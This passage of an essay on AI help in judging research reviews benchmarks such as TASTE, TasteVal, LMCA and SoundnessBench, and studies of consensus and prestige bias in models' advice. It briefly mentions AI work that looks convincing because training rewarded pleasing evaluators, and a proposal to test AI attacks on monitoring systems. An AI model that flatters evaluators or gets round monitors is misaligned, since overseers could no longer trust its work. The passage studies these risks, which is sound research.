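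A model can also reject a true claim when a user mentions a recent result that the model has no information about. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes an example. A couple of days after a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was announced, its author asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found".

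### What carries over to alignment

The mathematical successes depended on a precise statement, a check that took little effort, and many attempts. Alignment claims range from meeting all of these conditions to meeting none.

| Claim | Precise statement | Cheap check | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compensated agent never gains by causing a press | Yes | Yes, by arithmetic | Yes |
| A particular chatbot never reveals a password in its instructions | Yes | Yes, by running the chatbot | Yes |
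| Training on human ratings will keep a superhuman AI honest | No | No | No |

To test the claim about the compensated agent, a model could write a program that generates thousands of small situations, each with a few actions and outcomes. The program would calculate the agent's preferred action in each situation and flag those where that action makes a press more likely. Some flags would be harmless, because the best action may raise the chance of a press by accident, but a person could examine them in minutes. This search could well find the coin case, and it would work just as well for a variant of f(a) that nobody has analysed.

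A claim needn't be mathematical to be tested with a counterexample. For the password claim, a counterexample is a conversation in which the chatbot reveals the password, and anyone with access to the chatbot can replay that conversation. Many claims about how existing AI systems behave can be tested the same way.

The third claim is closer to what alignment researchers most want to know. But testing it would require definitions of "honest" and "superhuman", and nobody can test a system that does not exist yet. By contrast, many of the Erdős problems can be stated in a sentence or two. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from these problems.

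Making many attempts can do more harm than good when there is no quick way to check the results. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to get its results on 372, and Leech and colleagues found that 42% of those results came with a complete Lean proof. Suppose a model instead made 4,000 attempts to refute an alignment proposal, and each produced a persuasive argument that took an expert an hour to assess. Assessing them all would take about two years of full-time work.

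Making a claim precise enough to check can also remove the part that mattered. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement matches what they meant. A proof that some new formula meets all five requirements would not show what a system should do when it receives a shutdown command halfway through constructing a building.

A researcher can still separate the precise part of a proposal from the rest and ask the model to prove or refute it. The request should list every condition and require an explicit numerical counterexample if the claim is false. If the model gives one, the researcher should redo the arithmetic and then ask which extra condition would rule it out. In the coin example, that condition would be that the agent can't make a press depend on how the coin lands. An agent able to build arms could easily break that condition,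 so adding it would not make the scheme work.

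## Judging alignment proposals before there are results

Many alignment proposals are stated too loosely to be refuted by a counterexample, so someone has to judge whether they are promising. Experts disagree about this so often that it is hard to say what answer a model should give.

In December 2023, the website AI-Plans held a contest for critiques of alignment work. One entry criticised a paper on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Ramana Kumar, one of the judges, gave the entry 9 out of 10 for accuracy. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie gave it 7, and an anonymous judge who found it far too pessimistic gave it 4. Nate Soares, first author of *Corrigibility*, gave it 2 out of 10 overall because it "doesn't hit what i consider the key critiques". Segerie and the anonymous judge preferred this entry to another critique of the same paper, but Soares preferred the other one.

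Another entry discussed a proposal close to the compensation scheme, in which an agent's goals would ignore how its actions affect its off button. The critique expressed doubt that anybody could train an agent to ignore its button. Kumar and another judge, Peter Park, gave the critique 8 for accuracy. Soares gave it 2 and wanted it to identify the kind of flaws that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used to find in utility indifference.

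Some of this disagreement is only apparent. An accurate critique can still miss what matters, so a 9 for accuracy is compatible with a 2 overall. But accuracy scores of 8 and 2 do conflict. A model that gave the first entry 5.5 would match the average of the panel's four scores but none of the individual scores.

### Why conceptual work is harder to evaluate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* In some fields, researchers can measure success with a number, such as how well a model predicts text. In sciences like biology, people have to interpret the results, but experiments and mathematics settle many disputes. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, has neither kind of check. People judge a claim by thinking and arguing about it, and no later result shows who was right. Carlsmith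 infers from the persistent disagreements in these fields that humans are fairly bad at evaluating such work.

Alignment research includes all three kinds. A team can report a number when it reduces how often a model cheats on its tests, but usually not when it criticises a plan for controlling future systems. The compensation scheme raises formal questions, like the one the coin case settles, and conceptual ones, such as whether the five requirements in *Corrigibility* are the right ones.

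Carlsmith points to a further difficulty when an AI does the research. Researchers can usually assume that a colleague is trying to do good work, but an AI's work may look convincing because training rewarded the AI for pleasing its evaluators. Researchers therefore have to rely more on the work itself when they judge it.

Models may still be good at conceptual research. Carlsmith found the models of 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and points out that conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. The number of purely conceptual questions also shrinks over time as some become testable. For example, researchers can now test some claims about deceptive AI systems that were once purely theoretical.

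Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it, and is optimistic about empirical work because experiments provide feedback. But nobody has that feedback when deciding whether to run an experiment. At that stage, an empirical proposal can be as hard to judge as a philosophical one.

### Choosing between two proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the AI safety proposal that experienced researchers prefer. They started with 93 human proposals from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals. After Baig and colleagues filtered the questions and added some of their own, the model wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. All the proposals were for empirical research. One was to measure whether an AI system can attack a monitoring system more easily if it can observe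 side effects such as delays.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone, spending about six minutes on it, and then again after discussing it in pairs. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues checked whether a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

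Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only where a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and with around 70 comparisons in each group, that rise could be due to chance. Baig and colleagues found a clearer effect when they applied a further filter, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Agreement on proposals for different questions then rose from 64% to 79%.

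The final benchmark has 92 pairs, on which the researchers agree an estimated 77% of the time. These are the easy cases, in which someone was confident and saw a large difference in quality. When a researcher is choosing between two decent ideas, expert agreement is closer to the 53% for unfiltered pairs, and there may be no consensus for a model to match.

In the recorded discussions, 37% of the researchers' disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, found it unclear or did not know of relevant earlier work, or because the researchers were unsure how closely a proposal had to answer the question. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work on new kinds of data, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. An experiment could eventually settle the disagreements about expectations, but not those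 about how much each quality matters.

### How the models did on TASTE

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, with 60%. The others ranged down to about 41%, and none of them differed reliably from guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank the models. Even Fable 5's score is weak evidence that it does better than guessing, because the best of 19 models guessing independently at random would reach 60% about four times in ten.

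Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's results were not just luck. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and was 58% when it rated proposals one at a time. But it needed the scoring guide that the human researchers had used, and its score fell to 46% without any guidance. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached 66% when it had both the guide and examples of the researchers' judgments. Baig and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that models often used such examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which would not help them judge a new proposal.

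Fable 5 was right about 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right about only a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. On such pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, contrary to the scoring guide. When Baig and colleagues left the question out, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Eighteen pairs are very few, but a researcher with two ideas for the same problem could try describing them without stating the problem. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 points.

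The way the benchmark was built may make models look worse at judging proposals than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote many drafts for each question, graded them and kept the best. This removed many of the flaws that models can detect, so the remaining differences in quality may mostly be ones that models miss. Human proposals, which vary more, might be easier for a model to rank. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators acknowledged that the benchmark is small and expected most of its immediate value to come from the method of collecting human judgments.

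### Choosing experiments with feedback

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), another benchmark with a similar name, seems to contradict these results. It found in October that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The first model then designs the next experiment, and this repeats for up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. This separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

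The study compared how much computing experts and models needed to reach the same result. If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result.

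| | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the model | Two written proposals | One research problem, with data |
| Decision | Which proposal is better | Which experiment to run next |
| Feedback | None | A score after each experiment |
| Standard | Researchers' preferences | Measured results |

In TasteVal, a model that tries a poor idea soon sees a poor score and can try something else. It can do well by learning quickly from its mistakes, even if its first guesses are no better than an expert's. In TASTE, a model judging a proposal has only its first guess. Jaffe and Sherburn also count choosing a problem as part of research taste, but their tasks fix the problem in advance, and they deliberately chose problems with quick feedback.

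Part of the contrast may be due to progress in models, because Opus 5.5 came out after the TASTE results. But the tasks differ enough to explain why a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

Which of the two tasks a project resembles matters to a researcher. Suppose a student wants to find the version of f(a) that makes a simulated agent tamper least with its shutdown button. The simulation provides a score, so a model can probably help choose the experiments. But there is no score for whether a simulated agent is a good guide to a system that could persuade its programmers not to press the button, so the student can't use one to correct a bad judgment on that question.

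### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques, each paired with the position it criticizes and rated for how good it is. The subjects include AI safety, ethics, decision theory and politics. Rating critiques avoids the question of whether the position itself is right. Philosophers have argued about utilitarianism for centuries without settling it, but both sides can often agree that a particular objection is relevant, or that it fails.

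Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- Centrality: how important the attacked part is to the position
- Strength: how successfully the critique attacks that part
- Correctness: how far its claims are true
- Clarity: how unambiguous it is after careful reading
- Dead weight: how much of it has nothing to do with criticising the position
- Single issue: how far it keeps to one problem
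- Overall: its quality as a whole

One of the positions recommends approval voting, in which people can vote for any number of candidates, partly because it spares them from voting strategically. A critique objects that voters still have to think strategically about which candidates to approve. Four experts rated the critique's correctness between 0.96 and 1, but its overall quality only between 0.27 and 0.35, because avoiding strategic voting is just one of the system's claimed advantages. Rating accuracy and centrality separately would also have made the AI-Plans scores easier to interpret, since Soares's complaint about missing the key critiques was largely about centrality, while Kumar's 9 was for accuracy.

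To score a model, Cooper and colleagues compare its overall ratings with an expert's for every pair of critiques of the same position. If the model orders the pair correctly, the loss is 0. If not, the loss is the difference between the expert's two ratings, so it is larger when the model confuses a good critique with a terrible one than when it confuses two similar ones. Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model wrongly ranks the second above the first but puts the third last. Its loss is 0.4 on the misordered pair and 0 on the other two, for an average of 0.13, whereas random guessing would average 0.27.

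On the real dataset, random guessing had a loss of 0.173. GPT-5 did best with 0.080, and Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.090, a difference within the margin of error. Longer reasoning made no clear difference. In ten comparisons between similar models with and without it, the models with longer reasoning did better in six, worse in three and the same in one, and most of the differences were small. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train models to reason mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the skill did not carry over to this task.

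### A hidden "ought"

One example from the dataset shows how a model can be taken in by a bad critique. Philosophers commonly hold that no set of facts about how things are can prove how they ought to be. The position claims to have found an exception:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

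The conclusion follows from the two premises, which both look like statements of fact. The first critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". But premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

Another critique is that premise 2 already contains an "ought". If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. That is a moral claim, so the argument does not start from facts alone. The experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

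Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 overall and full marks for correctness. It acknowledged that premise 1 describes a belief, but said the objection identified the flaw precisely. Like the good critique, the bad one is short and clear, makes a familiar philosophical objection and correctly suspects a hidden "ought", but it blames the wrong premise. Similarly, a critic could rightly suspect that the compensation scheme gives an agent bad incentives, but claim that it always makes the agent protect its button. In the coin case the agent does the opposite, so a student who believed the critic would try to repair the wrong part of the scheme.

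### Newer scores on the same kind of task

All of these models came out before October 2025, and newer ones do better. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking loss of 0.050 with reasoning and 0.065 without. This suggests that reasoning now helps the stronger models, though the evaluation was small and may not have used exactly the same critiques as in 2025.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe an enlarged dataset, now called LMCA, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. They also changed the scoring. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Because the experts do not fully agree, even an ideal judge would probably score about 85. In August 2026, the best models were still well below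 that, but Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach it within about a year.

The index combines LMCA with tests of consistency and decision theory. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of about 91, but it performed near chance on TASTE. When a model judges a critique, it has a specific argument to examine, whereas choosing between two proposals requires it to predict which project would teach people more. Researchers will probably get more reliable help by asking a model whether a particular objection succeeds than whether a proposal is promising.

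High agreement with these ratings is limited evidence, however. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques, so the scores largely measure how well a model matches Cooper's judgment. According to the 2025 paper, the good and bad critiques also differ in style. The long critiques the researchers wrote are almost always strong, and those written by models are more often weak, so a model could earn a decent score by recognizing whether a researcher or a model wrote each critique.

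Some models seem to have the opposite weakness. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-27B gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the 58 model-written critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower. It gave scores that high to only 10% of equally bad critiques by humans. The dataset exaggerates this problem because it deliberately includes some critiques that earlier model judges overrated. Still, someone who has one model write objections and another select the best may end up with objections that read well but make no sense. Training on a few hundred expert ratings eliminated these very high scores, and the improvement persisted when the critiques were reworded.

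### Approving unsound plans

A proposal can have a good question but an experiment that can't answer it. Suppose the student wants to test whether a new version of f(a) stops an agent from pressing its own button, but the simulated agent has no way to reach the button. The agent will never press it, whatever the formula. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect such problems before anybody runs the experiment.

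Ho and colleagues used papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments and left out the results. They called a proposal sound if reviewers gave the paper an average soundness score of at least 3, and unsound if the average was 2 or less. They dropped papers with scores in between and papers on which reviewers disagreed. This left 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

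With an ordinary prompt, 12 models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. Nobody had told the models that the author liked the idea, so a tendency to agree with the user can't easily explain the false approvals. When Ho and colleagues told the models to judge a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong and well justified, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones.

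The table shows what this means for 100 sound and 100 unsound proposals. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary prompt, and the second is for the harsh one.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sound proposals | 92 → 36 | 8 → 64 |
| 100 unsound proposals | 74 → 20 | 26 → 80 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models made 92 correct approvals and 26 correct rejections, or 118 correct verdicts out of 200. With the harsh prompt, they made 36 correct approvals and 80 correct rejections, or 116 correct verdicts. The harsh prompt led them to reject far more proposals of both kinds, but they didn't get better at telling the two apart.

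Suppose, for example, that a model privately scores proposals from 1 to 10 and approves those that reach a pass mark. Five sound proposals get 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and five unsound ones get 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. With a pass mark of 5, the model approves all the sound proposals but also four unsound ones, so six of its ten verdicts are correct. With a pass mark of 9, it rejects all the unsound proposals but also four sound ones, so six are again correct. Every pass mark in between also gives six correct verdicts.

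To do better, the model has to score the two groups differently. If every unsound proposal scored two points lower, a pass mark of 6 would give eight correct verdicts. The AUC, the measure of ranking used earlier for novelty grades, would rise from 0.68 to 0.92, whereas changing the pass mark does not affect it.

A model's pass mark can still be too low or too high, and a prompt that makes one model suitably strict can make another useless. Claude Opus 4.6 was too lenient with the ordinary prompt, and the harsh prompt raised its correct verdicts from 125 to 139 out of 200. GPT-5.4 fell from 139 to 100 because it rejected everything when given the harsh prompt.

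### How human experts compare

The reviewers had read whole papers, so their soundness scores may depend on results that the models never saw. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

These verdicts can also be used to compare people with models. The published percentages, combined with the group sizes, show that the researchers approved 69 of the 119 proposals that reviewers had found sound and 17 of the 208 they had found unsound.

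| Judge of the 327 proposals | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58% | 8% | 50 |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 84% | 65% | 18 |
| Average model, harsh prompt | 27% | 16% | 11 |

The human researchers were strict too, but they rejected mostly the right proposals. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the ordinary prompt, had a difference of 38 points. The researchers did not see the results either, so missing information can't explain all of the models' failures. The comparison covers only machine learning, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are now several versions old.

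Giving a model access to earlier papers did not solve the problem. ScholarEval, which uses published work to evaluate ideas, approved nearly every proposal at moderate pass marks. In the part of the test set where Ho and colleagues examined it most closely, it approved 73% of the sound proposals and 66% of the unsound ones at a higher pass mark.

A researcher can still learn something from these verdicts, mostly from those that go against the prompt's bias. Suppose half of a researcher's plans are unsound. At the average rates for the ordinary prompt, an approval lowers the chance that a plan is unsound only from 50% to 45%. A rejection raises it to 76%, because this prompt inclines the models to approve and they rarely reject a plan. With the harsh prompt, a rejection raises the chance only to 56%, but an approval lowers it to 36%.

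Models are much better at spotting severe flaws. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and changed them so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. So GPT-5.4 would probably notice that the student's agent can't reach its button. It might well miss a subtler version of the same flaw, such as a simulation in which the agent can reach the button but pressing it never benefits the agent, whichever formula the student uses.

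## Whether models pull researchers toward consensus

Advice that barely affects one project can still change a field if thousands of researchers get the same advice. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, mention a common concern that AI-assisted search will draw researchers back to the works everyone already knows. The full argument has three premises:

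1. Models' advice favours established work, such as famous papers and popular approaches.
2. Researchers act on this advice.
3. Different models lean the same way, so researchers who consult different models still get similar advice.

If all of this is true, researchers drop more of their unusual ideas and the field explores fewer directions.

A model has consensus bias if it underrates an idea because few people hold it or work on it. A low opinion of unusual ideas isn't necessarily bias, because most of them fail. Suppose 5 of 100 unusual proposals eventually succeed, compared with 20 of 100 conventional ones. A model would be biased if it gave an unusual proposal a 1% chance, but not if it gave it 5%. This bias is hard to measure because nobody tries most unusual ideas. Some researchers therefore test for a simpler bias by changing a paper's apparent status, such as its authors' university,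 and checking whether the model's verdict changes even though the content is the same.

Even accurate, unbiased advice can narrow a field if every team gets the same advice and follows it. Suppose ten teams are choosing between approach A, which has a 50% chance of working, and approach B, which has an independent 20% chance, and one team is enough to find out whether an approach works. If a model correctly advises every team to choose A and they all do, the field has a 50% chance of success. If one team tries B instead, the chance that at least one approach works rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%.

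### Famous papers and famous universities

Models that suggest references from memory strongly favour highly cited papers. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 journal papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. About 43% of the 274,951 references it suggested matched real works. Roughly 90% of those works were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references.

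Some of this lean may come from what the model has memorized. GPT-4o is more likely to reproduce a famous title correctly, and an obscure paper with a garbled title would have dropped out of the comparison. A model that searches relies less on memorized titles, so its lean may be weaker.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested how models use references within an argument. They removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 language-processing papers published in 2025. Six models, including GPT-5.1, then filled each gap with a new sentence and the same number of references. Some models chose papers with about four times as many citations as the papers the original authors had cited for the same purpose.

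The models were also less critical. Authors used 19% of their citations to disagree with a paper or contrast it with their own work, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. When an author had been critical, the model's sentence endorsed the work it cited in 12.5% to 31% of cases. Giving GPT-5.1 web search hardly changed this. For critical citations, the models also picked papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the authors' choices.

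A researcher looking for a refutation often needs recent critical papers. For a new variant of the compensation scheme, a model might suggest *Corrigibility*, the best-known paper, and miss a newer post that refutes the variant. But the models in this test were filling gaps in finished papers, and a direct request for criticism could produce different references.

People have biases too, and some are stronger than the models'. Among the citations that Liu and colleagues could trace through a network of co-authors, human researchers cited themselves or direct collaborators 7% to 10% of the time, compared with less than 1.6% for every model. A model may therefore lead researchers to work that nobody in their circle reads. Models can also recover forgotten work, as they did in the Erdős searches.

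The evidence on whether models favor prestigious institutions is mixed. Lin, Peng and Fang (2024), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models for Novelty Assessment in Scholarly Publications*, used SchNovel, a benchmark of 15,000 pairs of papers that treats the later paper in each pair as more novel. In one experiment, they told GPT-4o-mini that the later paper came from a top research university and the earlier one from a teaching university, then swapped the labels. For most age gaps between the papers, the model was right more often when the later paper had the prestigious label. But it was most accurate with no labels, whereas a simple bias toward the prestigious university should have made it most accurate when the later paper had that label. This evidence is weak because the experiment used one pair of universities and only 100 pairs of papers for each age gap.

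*Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a larger audit in which models, acting as editors and reviewers, judged real manuscripts with randomly assigned authors. Papers attributed to less prestigious institutions received lower quality scores in every field. Showing the authors' identities also reduced recommendations to reject by about a quarter, for example from 20% to 15%. Because the manuscripts stayed the same, a justified low prior on unusual ideas can't explain these differences. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), some reviews written by models cite the affiliation openly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite flagged weaker institutions as a possible concern and never mentioned strong ones. Another model sometimes overcompensated and gave the paper from the weaker institution the higher score.

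Favouring famous universities is different from favouring established views, since an unusual idea can come from a famous university. A researcher can easily avoid the first bias by removing names and affiliations before asking for an assessment, but removing signs that an idea is unusual is much harder. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports more relevant evidence from Tian and others, who found in 2024 that models' recommendations focused on incremental research rather than work that disrupts a field.

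### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

One might expect a model that favours consensus to propose what most of a field is about to do. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested how closely models' proposals match later research. They collected the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Agents running on six models searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Zhong and colleagues then compared the proposals with papers published in the same fields between January and August 2026.

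The comparison used short summaries with five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A model judge decided which parts of each 2026 paper agreed with a similar proposal, and rarer kinds of agreement counted for more. Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with each other to get a human baseline for agreement. The proposals reached about 18% of that baseline on ideas and 26% on the papers they cited.

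Most of the agreement was about which problems to study. In machine learning systems, proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash on assigned topics matched the problem of 1.8% of the 2026 papers and the approach of 0.1%. The 2026 papers matched each other's problems in 28% of cases and approaches in 4%. Telling the agents which topics were popular did not bring them closer to the researchers' choices. Two models trained before 2026 matched more ideas than four later ones whose training data might have included the papers.

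So models do not simply reproduce a field's next steps. They could still favour the 2025 consensus, which researchers may have abandoned by 2026. *IdeaTaste* does not measure that preference.

Low agreement would be good if the models had found promising directions that people had overlooked. To check this, 11 experienced reviewers assessed 96 of the proposals and 96 of the papers without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a counterpart in the other. The table gives their average scores out of 100.

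| | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals with a matching paper | 39 | 54 |
| Proposals without one | 38 | 47 |
| Papers with a matching proposal | 50 | 69 |
| Papers without one | 49 | 72 |

The proposals that resembled no 2026 paper had the lowest expected success, and Zhong and colleagues conclude they were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. This suggests that skepticism about a model's unusual ideas is at least partly justified. But each group had only 48 documents, so the difference between 54 and 47 could be due to chance. The papers also had an advantage, because somebody had already carried out the research, and projects that fail early rarely become papers. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so the comparison was only partly blind.

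The scores are also predictions by human reviewers, who may themselves prefer familiar ideas. If they do, a model that shares this preference will look more accurate than one that favours bolder ideas. This is a general problem for tests of consensus bias.

### Whether researchers follow the advice

The ICLR feedback trial and the *LitPivot* study showed that some researchers change their work after a model comments on it. Both studies measured whether people accepted the comments, but not whether the comments moved them towards established work. An ICLR reviewer could, for example, make a complaint more specific without becoming more conventional. The reporting gap suggests one way advice could discourage original work, but Zyskind tested its effect only on models playing researchers.

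Kusumegi and colleagues studied what researchers read and cite, and found the opposite of what the argument predicts. Using records of 246 million visits to papers on arXiv, they compared how visits from Bing and from Google changed after February 2023, when Microsoft added a chat assistant based on GPT-4 to Bing. Relative to Google's users, Bing's users opened books 26% more often, and the papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations.

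Kusumegi and colleagues also followed authors whose abstracts began to show statistical signs of AI writing. Compared with similar authors, they became 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and had slightly fewer citations.

The effects on the age and fame of references are small, and neither comparison proves that the models caused them. The chat assistant may have attracted new Bing users who already had different reading habits. Signs of AI writing in an abstract show that an author used a model for prose, but not that the model helped choose the references. The data end in June 2024, before tools that search for many minutes and write long reports became common.

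These results contradict those of Algaba and colleagues less directly than they seem to. GPT-4o generated references from memory, and these went straight into the analysis, whereas Bing searched the web and the authors chose what to cite. A bias in a model's suggestions can shrink or disappear by the time a paper is finished. To show that models narrow research, a study therefore has to measure what researchers do as well as what models suggest.

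### One lean in many models

Human advisers can be conservative too, so a fair test compares a model with the colleague or supervisor a researcher would otherwise ask. But prejudices differ from one supervisor to another, so a student whose idea bores one may find another who likes it. If all the leading models share the same bias, the student is less likely to get a different opinion by asking a second model.

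In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model received 30 randomly chosen papers from the set and could cite at most ten. It was given their real titles and abstracts, with made-up authors and years and no citation counts.

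The 12 most-cited papers received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with the roughly 16% expected if a model had no preferences among the papers. The models also tended to cite the same papers. Across the 120 papers, the average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.65. Models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company.

Mixing the models therefore helped only a little. Even the best mixture, which left out the eight models with the strongest preferences, had about 55% of the average model's excess concentration. Pooling models seems to help more in searches for errors, although AI reviewers' findings overlap there too.

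Eight experts did the same task for 53 of the 120 prompts, and their combined choices looked almost random. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the models' shared preferences can't just reflect relevance that any competent reader would notice. One annotator did most of the expert work, but leaving that annotator out did not change the result. Near-random choices can also come from rushed work, not only from differing preferences.

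The models' choices depended mostly on the abstracts' content. When other models reworded the abstracts, GPT-5 mini still preferred nearly the same papers. It tended to choose papers on core methods and theory over applied ones. It is unclear whether models learned this preference from real citation patterns or converged on similar criteria for a citable paper.

In trial runs without the limit of ten citations, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were no more concentrated than random choices would be. A researcher who asks for the five most important papers will therefore be more affected by the models' shared preferences than one who asks for everything relevant and chooses from the list.

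New ideas from different models also resemble each other. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They then asked nine models for a new idea based on each set of earlier works. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were motivated by a missing connection between separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the researchers' ideas. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the researchers'.

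The set-up probably exaggerates the difference. The models received several papers and instructions to find gaps across them, which encouraged them to connect the papers. The researchers had no such instructions and had read far more than eight papers. Still, all nine models responded in much the same way, so many researchers who make this request will probably get the same kind of idea.

Researchers rarely make identical requests, however, and *IdeaTaste* found that models' proposals were more varied when each agent had its own topic. Zhong and colleagues measured diversity by how rarely the parts of a proposal also appeared in similar proposals by the same model. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was given only the general field, its diversity scores were between 13 and 19 out of 100, compared with 84 to 88 for the 2026 papers. When each agent had its own topic and could look up earlier proposals,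 the scores rose to between 52 and 63. K2 Horizon, another model, scored between 77 and 83 with assigned topics alone. Researchers who bring their own questions to a model should therefore get more varied ideas than researchers who ask it what to work on.

There is less evidence here about whether people who use models end up with similar ideas. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, which argues that tools like ChatGPT can make people's creative ideas more alike. This may not hold for research, where a person may spend months reading and running experiments after the conversation.

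### AI methods and the range of science

The best-known evidence for the argument's conclusion is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature*. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They used a language model to classify the papers by title and abstract, and found that 310,957 (0.75%) used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers per year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

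To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper's title and abstract into a point, so that papers on similar subjects lay close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that did not. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists to popular problems with plenty of data.

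It would be worrying if each scientist gained from using AI while science as a whole explored less. But the study provides little evidence about advice from chat assistants, because it defines AI very broadly. The most common methods in its sample include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which dates from the early twentieth century and summarises many measurements with a few numbers. These methods analyse data but don't advise researchers on which project to pursue.

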